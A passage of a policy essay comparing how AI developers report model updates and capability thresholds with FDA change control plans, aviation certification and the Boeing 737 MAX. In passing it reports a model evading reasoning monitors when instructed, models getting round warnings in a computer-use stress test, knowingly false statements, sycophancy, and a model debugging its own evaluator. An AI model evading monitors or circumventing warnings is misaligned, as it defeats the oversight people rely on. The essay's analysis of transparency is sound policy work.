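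Comparing a model with a stronger one also reveals little about its refusals or behaviour. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. Anthropic judged its alignment risk to be very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. A customer moving from Sonnet 4.6 would not have learned this if Anthropic had published cards only for frontier models.

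xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. An adviser to the company said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no results to examine. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were among the critics. They worked for competitors, which is a reason for caution, but anyone could confirm that the card was missing. There was also a particular reason to ask about testing, because Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X the day before the release.

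Google and xAI became more prompt about publishing model cards. In November 2025, Google published one when it released Gemini 3 Pro, as did xAI when it released Grok 4.1.

### Fable 5.1 and an earlier snapshot

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stronger safeguards. In their joint card, Anthropic compares them mainly with Mythos 5 and Opus 5 and states which configuration it used for each test, so readers can see what became worse as well as what improved. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also more likely to make knowingly false statements when a system prompt called for them and the harm seemed low.

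The Mythos 5.1 card contains new dangerous-capability results. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Biology experts rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model equal or worse. METR, an outside organization, tested the model on automated AI research, and Anthropic reports that the findings were consistent with its own view that the model remains well below Anthropic's human researchers.

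The card is inconsistent about which version produced the biology results. Anthropic introduces its risk findings by saying it ran all the evaluations in that part of the card on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it says several biology scores came from an earlier snapshot trained without refusals. The human testers generally used an earlier snapshot too.

Removing refusals for these tests is sensible, but the snapshot's age also matters, as the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview showed. Anthropic calls the earlier snapshot representative. It could support that claim by publishing both snapshots' scores on the same automated tests.

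Anthropic handled a change to one of its tests better. It had updated a set of virology questions and ran the older models on the new version:

| Model | Score on the old version | Score on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 0.58 |

Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 when both were scored on the same version of the test. If Anthropic had instead compared Mythos 5.1's new score with Mythos 5's old one, the update would have looked like a small improvement. Anthropic does not consider any of the differences between the two versions of the test meaningful, but a table that mixed them could have misled readers.

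### Two updates from OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in ChatGPT without changing the models' names. Two other products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, kept the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published on the day of the update, distinguishes the versions by month.

OpenAI ran new capability tests at maximum reasoning effort and gave the August versions the same risk ratings and safeguards as the July ones. It ran the safety tests at the lowest effort setting because that setting accounts for the vast majority of use. Both choices make sense, but readers cannot tell from the safety tests whether the model refuses as reliably when it reasons for longer.

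They also learn little about how the August version of Sol differs from the July version. The tables on refusals and mental health compare the August version only with GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI describes the training data in general terms and does not explain what it changed.

In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1 per cent of the new Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7 per cent for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI said it had seen no such decline in online trials and promised to investigate the discrepancy. It looked for undesirable responses in these trials, which makes them better evidence than the trial before the failed GPT-4o update, which measured user approval. But OpenAI gives no figures for them, so readers cannot check its claim.

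OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in late September, a day after it abandoned the more advanced GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reported how the new model compared with both its predecessor and the flagship:

| Test of behaviour (lower is better) | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
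|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a computer-use safety stress test | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get round warnings | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

In these tests, GPT-6.1 Sol behaved much better than the model it replaced, but it misbehaved more often than Astra. Both comparisons are helpful because a customer might switch from Astra to save money.

OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches Astra at programming tasks for a fifth of the price. Astra is rated Critical in cybersecurity, so a reader would want to know how close GPT-6.1 Sol comes to it at hacking, but neither news report mentions a cyber rating for the new model.

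The next table compares the two documents on the points that matter most for reassessment.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 card | GPT-5.6 August update |
|---|---|---|
| Version used for comparison | Mythos 5, Opus 5 and the August Risk Report | GPT-5.5 Instant for most safety tests; July's GPT-5.6 for risk ratings |
| List of changes | Changes in capability and safeguards; training only in general terms | Changes to ChatGPT; training only in general terms |
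| New dangerous-capability results | Yes | Yes |
| Results or safeguards carried over | Some biology results from an earlier snapshot | July's safeguards |
| Inference settings and tools | Extended thinking, web search and research tools for the expert biology tests | Lowest effort for safety tests, maximum for capability tests |
| Outside testing | Yes, including METR | No separate section |

Length is a poor guide to how well a document answers these questions. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called an earlier OpenAI card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. Yet OpenAI's much shorter August document sets out its reasoning-effort settings on the first page.

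### Has California's law changed what companies publish?

California's SB 53 has required transparency reports since January 2026, and companies now seem to write their documents with it in mind. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card refers to a compliance framework that covers both the California law and the EU code, and describes outside testing as part of that framework. In a footnote to its August update, OpenAI tells readers how to contact the company and where to find a list of supported languages, two details the law requires.

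It is harder to show that the law made either company disclose more about safety. Both were already publishing system cards for their main models before 2026, and OpenAI had also published addenda for smaller updates, such as GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The EU code and the security incidents of summer 2026 may also have influenced the latest documents.

The law may matter more for companies that publish late. A large developer that released a new frontier model today and waited six weeks to publish its report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would risk a penalty.

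### Changes to the documents themselves

Developers also correct their documents after publication, and some corrections affect how to interpret a result. Six days after releasing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one part of its *System Card* (2026), which matters to anyone comparing the result reported there with another model's.

The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mixes trivial edits with important ones. In one entry, Anthropic made the capitalisation in its footnotes consistent, and in another it corrected a score from 70.7 to 70.6 per cent. Next to that correction, where a reader could easily have missed it, is a change to Anthropic's promise to report on the sabotage risk of future models. The promise had covered "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" and now covers "all future frontier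 models" above that level. Adding "frontier" could exclude some models, though Anthropic explained that the new wording matched its original commitment.

OpenAI's change log for Astra records that the company revised the model's scores on a health test because of a misconfiguration, but it doesn't give the old scores. OpenAI also removed a "previous metric comparison plot to reduce confusion" from the section on whether Astra reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. Both edits may have improved the card, but without the earlier version, readers cannot judge how much either one changed what the card shows about Astra.

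Developers can also change the threshold between releases. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that the old threshold covered models that could significantly help attackers, while the new one covers only models that could stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. The new threshold is harder to reach, and thezvi objected that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card. If a developer raises a threshold between two releases, both models can be "below the threshold" even though the second would have crossed the old one.

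### What a useful notice would contain

The EU code offers a starting point. When a company updates its Model Report, it must include a changelog that explains how and why the report changed, with a version number and a date. The rule is about the report rather than the model, and the report goes to the AI Office, not the public. A public notice about an updated model would need to cover more:

- the exact version, when it went into service and which products use it;
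- the reference version, with scores for both versions on the same tests;
- what changed in the weights, system prompt, tools, inference limits, safeguards or access, and why;
- which tests the developer repeated, which older results it still relies on, and which snapshot produced each result;
- the token budget, number of attempts, tools and scaffold for each capability test;
- any outside testing, including how long the testers had and which version they used;
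- any change to the tests or capability thresholds since the last notice.

The notice should also state where a safeguard applies. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai largely dealt with the problem. A company that uses the model in its own product with its own system prompt would not automatically get that protection.

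For a small update, all of this could fit on one page. Suppose the March snapshot of Heron, the invented model, solves 10 of the 40 break-in tasks. The developer could report that it replaced the weights behind the alias to improve the model's programming, and that the score was 9 in January with the same harness and 5 million tokens per attempt. It could add that the known jailbreaks still failed, that it did not repeat the three weeks of red-teaming, and that nobody outside the company tested the new snapshot. A hospital using Heron could then decide whether the evidence was good enough for its purposes.

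When the developer adds web browsing in April, it would need to warn in the notice that the January red-teamers never tried planting instructions on web pages. This would be more informative than stating that Heron "remains below the threshold", because readers would learn which part of the old assessment no longer applies.

### Does detail help attackers and rivals?

A developer should not publish a working jailbreak or describe an unfixed gap in its classifier, because either would help attackers. It may also have to withhold the questions in a biology test, both for safety and to keep them out of later models' training data.

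Most of the information in a useful notice is less sensitive. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens in a test of designing DNA that evades screening by gene-synthesis companies. Readers can judge the model's capability from this result without learning how to design such DNA. An attacker can also discover many changes in a public model by using it, whereas a customer who doesn't run safety tests may have no way to learn that refusals have become weaker without a notice.

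Deciding whether to publish a weakness in monitoring is harder, because an attacker might try to exploit it. OpenAI disclosed that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers instruct it to. OpenAI was right to publish this, since companies that monitor their own Astra agents need to know that the method has become less reliable and could otherwise have relied on it too heavily.

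Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) offers a workable way to handle information that is too sensitive to publish. Anthropic may redact its Risk Reports to protect public safety, trade secrets or privacy, or to comply with the law. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. When the company commissions an outside review, the reviewers see almost everything and comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. Developers could mark omissions in update notices the same way, even if they could not arrange an outside review for every release.

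Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason not to publish an update notice. Readers need to know that the weights changed and what the developer hoped to improve, but they do not need the training recipe. Competitors can already run their own tests on a public model. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish many of the test settings that the notice would contain.

Companies may also hold back because the most open developer gives its critics the most material. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticises Anthropic for using Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software that evaluated it. The critic knew about this only because Anthropic had disclosed it, and acknowledged that the company's openness had made the analysis possible. A rule requiring every developer to answer the same questions would reduce this disadvantage of being open.

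### Too much paper

The objection to more paperwork is stronger. Anthropic published five system cards between 28 May and 1 September 2026. If each ran to 200 pages, a reader would have had 1,000 pages to read in just over three months. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* concentrates on what changed because system cards now appear so often.

That is a reason to put the changes first and the full results after them, for readers who want to check. Developers could also list typo corrections separately from changes to scores, test settings and promises. The length of the notice should depend on how much of the old assessment the update affects, so a new snapshot that translates better might need half a page.

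For each minor update, a developer could publish a two-sentence entry in a public log, naming the change and giving the evidence that it was minor, so that others could check. Publishing nothing would save more time, but it would leave the developer as the only judge of which updates are minor. If the developer had run no tests, it would say so in the entry, and an outside evaluator could decide whether to run some.

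## How are changes controlled in medical devices and aircraft, and what carries over to AI?

Makers of medical devices also decide whether an update is minor, but they apply a regulator's test and keep records that its inspectors can read. Aircraft manufacturers work under similar rules. Both industries have decades of experience with approvals that go out of date. The best-known case is the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a change made late in development contributed to two fatal crashes.

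### When a changed medical device needs a new review

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a notification showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if it later makes a major change to the device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

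FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this test to software. The effect can be good or bad, so a manufacturer that sets out to improve patients' outcomes significantly will probably need a new 510(k). For other changes, it works through these questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the manufacturer usually just documents it.
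2. Does it only restore the device to the specifications that the FDA last cleared? Again, a record is usually enough.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control? If so, the device probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Does it add or alter a protection that is necessary to prevent serious harm? This too probably requires a new 510(k).
5. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, the answer is the same.

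If the answer to every question is no, the manufacturer can usually record its reasons and go ahead.

The manufacturer answers these questions before it tests the changed device. If it judged the change minor, an unexpected test result makes it reconsider, but good results do not overturn a decision that the change was significant. AI developers such as OpenAI often rely more on light tests, and may do no further assessment if the scores are low.

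The fourth question would also cover a change that some AI policies miss. If Heron's developer loosened the classifier that blocks dangerous biology questions, the change would probably need a new review even if Heron had become no more capable, because the classifier protects against serious harm.

Manufacturers must consider several changes both separately and together, and compare the result with the most recently cleared version of the device. They can make small changes without a new 510(k) until the combined effect becomes significant. Manufacturers make this judgement themselves, though FDA inspectors can demand the records behind it.

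### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that often retrains its software on new data could need a new 510(k) submission each time. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device and, once the FDA approves it, can make the planned changes without a new submission.

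FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a three-part plan. An earlier version (2024) describes each part in detail.

The first part lists the planned modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining to improve accuracy or accepting images from a new make of scanner. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

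The second part is the protocol for making and testing those changes. It covers four matters:

- how the manufacturer will collect data, and keep the test data separate from the training data;
- how it will retrain the model, and what will prompt it to do so;
- which tests the new version must pass, with the pass marks set in advance;
- how it will install the update, tell users and monitor the results.

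The tests compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If the new version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the result and not implement the update.

The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests control those risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Without this analysis, a manufacturer could show that each change was safe alone but miss a harmful combination, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

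One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows the limits of a plan. A program monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the program stays within a set margin of the original's sensitivity. After one retraining, the manufacturer finds that the program can also predict instability before it starts. The plan includes no method for testing these predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can market the program for that use.

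In other examples, whether a new submission is needed depends on how the manufacturer makes a change or who uses the result. One company planned to retrain its ventilator software but had to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It needs a new submission even though the retraining was in the plan. So does a company that wants to offer patients a skin-lesion program approved for use by healthcare providers.

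A manufacturer that departs from its plan can face a court order or seizure of the device. It generally needs the FDA's authorisation to change the plan. AI developers, by contrast, can rewrite their own safety policies.

### How companies use these plans

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (finding the disease) and specificity (ruling it out). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to show that the update was not materially worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

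Most AI devices have no plan of this kind. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices it counted for 2024 (16.7 per cent) had one. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology.

The earlier study *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) found that retraining was even rarer. Fewer than 2 per cent of FDA-authorised AI devices had a reported update that involved retraining on new data. Experience with medical devices therefore shows that a regulator can approve planned changes to narrow AI products, but it provides few examples of the frequent retraining that is normal for frontier models.

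### The EU's rule on planned changes

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include most medical AI. Under Article 43, a provider that makes a substantial modification to a system must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

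Articles 3 and 43 largely agree, because both exclude changes planned in the first assessment. *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) suggests they may contradict each other, because Article 3 defines a modification by whether it affects compliance, and a planned change could affect compliance and still be exempt under Article 43.

In the United States, the FDA reviews the plan for changes to a medical device. In the EU, manufacturers must follow both the medical-device rules and the AI Act, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains. Providers of many other high-risk systems assess their own products, so no outside body has to approve their planned changes. The rule on planned changes does not apply to general-purpose models as such, whose updates fall under the separate duties and code described earlier.

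### Drift from one device to the next

Each new 510(k) clearance resets the baseline for later changes, and the newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for another device. The last device in a series can therefore differ greatly from the first, even if each is similar to the one before.

The standard example is a metal-on-metal artificial hip that its manufacturer recalled in 2010. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the hip's predicates (the earlier devices to which new ones are judged equivalent) through 95 devices and more than five decades. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, had recommended that the FDA replace the 510(k) process. It argued that showing a device is equivalent to an earlier one does not generally establish that either is safe and effective.

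Change control plans reduce this drift but do not end it. A manufacturer that uses an updated device as its predicate must compare its new product with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes later made under the plan. But once the FDA clears a later submission that includes those changes, the updated version can become a predicate. The EU code's "safe reference model" for general-purpose AI has the same weakness.

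### Minor and major changes to aircraft

An aircraft design needs a type certificate, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues in the United States. The FAA classifies a change to the design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major.

For a minor change to an aircraft, the manufacturer can use an approval method agreed with the FAA and need not submit its data first. For a major change, it must provide evidence that the changed aircraft meets the requirements. If the category is in doubt, the change is treated as major unless the manufacturer can show that its effect is negligible. Most AI policies instead leave the old assessment in place unless the developer finds that a change is material.

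A separate provision, the changed product rule, determines whether a modified aircraft must meet current safety standards or only those that applied to the original design. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it no longer hold. The FAA must consider each change together with all relevant earlier ones.

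After a significant change, the altered parts and any parts they affect must generally meet current standards. Exceptions include cases where this would be impractical or add little to safety. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole aircraft, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

The condition about assumptions carries over well to AI. Heron's January cyber result assumed no web access and at most 5 million tokens per attempt, and either assumption can fail even if the weights don't change. The rule on current standards is useful too. If Heron changes significantly in November, its developer should test it with the best methods available in November, even if it also reruns the January tests to measure how much the model has changed.

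### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending the 737's type certificate, which dated from 1967. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

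Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. The software activated only when both the nose angle and the g-force were high, and it could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-force condition, so a false reading from a single sensor could activate the system.

The safety analysis did not keep up with the change. According to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, Boeing did not submit certification documents explaining the change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed told the Inspector General they were unaware of it.

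In a 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation. Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the faulty sensor reading that could cause an activation, or the confusing alerts that would come with it.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, the flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide after the second crash. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once each time the nose rises too high.

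The FAA had already reassessed the risk after the first crash. According to the 2020 report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the agency estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the Boeing 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. A rule for when to reassess a product therefore needs a second rule, agreed in advance, for which results require withdrawing it from service.

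MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, was conventional software that Boeing expanded before certification rather than in aircraft already in service. *Regulating AI Adaptation* cites Boeing among companies whose accidents people have attributed to software or AI updates, but that description does not fit the MAX well. The closest AI parallel is a developer that assesses an early checkpoint and releases a stronger one, as may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

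The case also shows that a change can look minor because it affects a component the assessors already know. MCAS kept its name and purpose but gained much more authority. An AI developer makes a similar change when it raises a model's token budget, or lets an agent send messages it could previously only draft. The developer has to tell the team that assessed the original version about such changes.

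The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported in 2019 that separate groups had received only fragments of information about MCAS, so few people could see its full effect. The panel recommended that regulators evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft. For AI, this means testing the new weights, tools and safeguards together, in the form that customers will use.

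### A change plan for monthly updates

Frontier developers don't need a regulator's approval for a change control plan, but a plan for Heron shows what one could contain. Suppose that in January Heron's developer intends to update the model every month. The developer has expanded its cyber test from 40 break-in tasks to 200, and the January version solves 45 of them, the same proportion as before.

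The plan would permit further training of the January weights to improve programming, translation and office work. In total, this training could use at most a tenth of the computation used for Heron's original post-training. The tools, classifier, type of customer and limit of 5 million tokens per attempt would stay the same.

Before each update, the developer would run the following tests on the exact version it intended to release:

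| Measure | January version | Highest result allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in tasks solved, out of 200 | 45 | 55 |
| Dangerous biology requests answered with the classifier off, out of 500 | 5 | 10 |
| Known jailbreaks that get past both safeguards | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks in which Heron exceeds its instructions, out of 1,000 | 2 | 5 |

The limit of 55 comes from the earlier margin of 12.5 percentage points, with an allowance for chance. Every comparison is with January, so a series of small gains would eventually exceed the limit too.

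If an update failed its test, the previous snapshot would stay in service. The developer could retrain the update and test it again on fresh tasks, or carry out a full assessment of the affected risk. It could not raise the limit to make that month's update pass.

The impact assessment would explain how the permitted changes might cause harm. Improving Heron's programming skills could also make it better at exploiting software. Training it to refuse fewer harmless questions could make it less likely to refuse dangerous biology requests, and improving its planning for office work could help it carry out a long attack. The developer would train one trial version for each planned change and another that combined them all, then test all of these versions before adopting the plan.

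Several changes would fall outside:

- a new base model, or training aimed at hacking or biology;
- web browsing, longer reasoning or fine-tuning access, which Heron's developer added between April and June;
- a looser classifier, or access for a new kind of customer;
- any dangerous skill that the plan's tests do not measure, whoever discovers it.

Each of these would require the developer to reassess the affected risks before launch, or immediately if the skill appeared in a model already in use. Urgent fixes could follow the FDA's approach to cybersecurity. The developer could block a newly published jailbreak at once, as long as it checked that the fix had no other effect on the safeguards.

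The plan would expire after six months, because testing methods improve and outsiders learn more about the model. A full assessment would then set a new reference version. The developer would also keep the January version and test it alongside later ones, so that a large change could not build up unnoticed over several plans in a row.

### How well does the comparison hold?

Medical approval depends on an intended use, and a frontier model has no particular one. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) raises this problem even within medicine. Users can fine-tune or prompt a foundation model (a general model on which others build products) for many different tasks. The paper concludes that the FDA's general frameworks, including change control plans, do not fully account for this.

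A developer can partly avoid the problem by basing its plan on dangers rather than uses. Heron's plan limits a few measurable dangers, most of which the developer's capability thresholds already define, instead of listing everything customers might do with the model. But this works only for dangers someone has thought of, whereas a statement of intended use also excludes uses nobody has considered.

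In the patient-monitoring example, the new skill required a fresh submission because the manufacturer wanted to market it. But a frontier model's dangerous skills matter even if the developer never advertises them, and some users will look for them. A plan for such a model therefore has to cover what it can do when an expert tries to misuse it.

The FDA is considering how to handle general systems. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, appeared in August 2026 and proposes no new policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA's 26 questions cover a "competency-based" approach to evaluating devices before sale. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a manufacturer could retest a modified device on the same capabilities as the original, which is close to comparing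 a new version with a reference version.

These ideas are largely untested in practice. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

A plan also relies on the developer being able to predict the effects of training, which is difficult even for devices with a narrow purpose. In a case study of software that detects collapsed lungs, *Regulating AI Adaptation* found that retraining on data from a new hospital improved results there but could make them significantly worse at the original hospital. Training a frontier model can have much broader effects, as the research on emergent misalignment showed.

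However, the developer does not need to predict every effect if it tests the finished version and does not release updates that fail. The more serious weakness is that the tests may not cover the behavior that goes wrong. Under a plan written for GPT-4o in early 2025, the sycophantic update would have passed unless the plan included a test for sycophancy. Heron's plan therefore needs some open-ended testing each month by people who can stop an update when something seems wrong.

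Automated graders can also miss problems with an update. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers medical systems whose developers use an AI judge to select updates. The FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The paper proposes that clinicians independently evaluate any change a judge selects, because training a model to score well with the judge may raise its scores without improving care. Heron's developer should likewise avoid using one grader both to train an update and to decide whether it passes.

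The lack of an independent certifier is harder to overcome. The FDA must authorise a manufacturer's plan before it can be used. Without such a check, an AI developer could write limits that its next update was sure to meet, then rewrite them after a failure. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023) uses the FDA as a template for overseeing foundation models and argues that developers should have to prove safety to a regulator before release.

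The 737 MAX shows that a certifier can still fail if the company does not tell it about a change, or if the information reaches the wrong staff. Some Boeing employees were also authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. But Congress, the Inspector General and foreign regulators could later establish what Boeing had told the FAA, because the certification process left a record. A voluntary plan would be more credible if the developer published its limits in advance and had an outside body hold the test results.

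Independent evaluators could do some of this work. The FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could run benchmarks, maintain test data and carry out parts of a device's assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the EU, a developer could include its change plan in the Model Report so the AI Office could check later updates against it, though the code does not require the developer to wait for the office's approval.

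Regulators created change control plans for products that change faster than anyone can review them. This makes the plans less open to the objection people often raise first to borrowing from aviation, which is that certifying a new design takes years. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) argues that regulators designed approval for products that don't change, and treats these plans as the main way to extend it to medical agents that do. Under Heron's plan, most of the work happens in January, and an ordinary monthly update needs only automated tests and some human checking.

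However, a plan covers updates to only one model, so a company that releases a new base model every few months would have to write a new plan each time. It could reuse the format and many of the tests, but it would need to measure a new reference version and reconsider every limit. Plans would save the most work for models that stay in use for a year or more.

Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty when it authorises a generative AI device, in return for stronger monitoring, re-evaluation and change control afterwards. This trade is reasonable for a device that makes small, correctable mistakes, because monitoring can reveal a pattern before many patients are harmed. It would be a poor trade for a frontier model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the first failure might be a catastrophe.

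If a manufacturer builds a medical device on a frontier model, the device could change because OpenAI or Anthropic moved an alias to a new snapshot, without any action by the manufacturer. The FDA's paper includes a question about such updates. The manufacturer could protect itself by using a fixed snapshot and testing each replacement under its own plan, but it would need the model's developer to keep the old snapshot available until those tests were finished.
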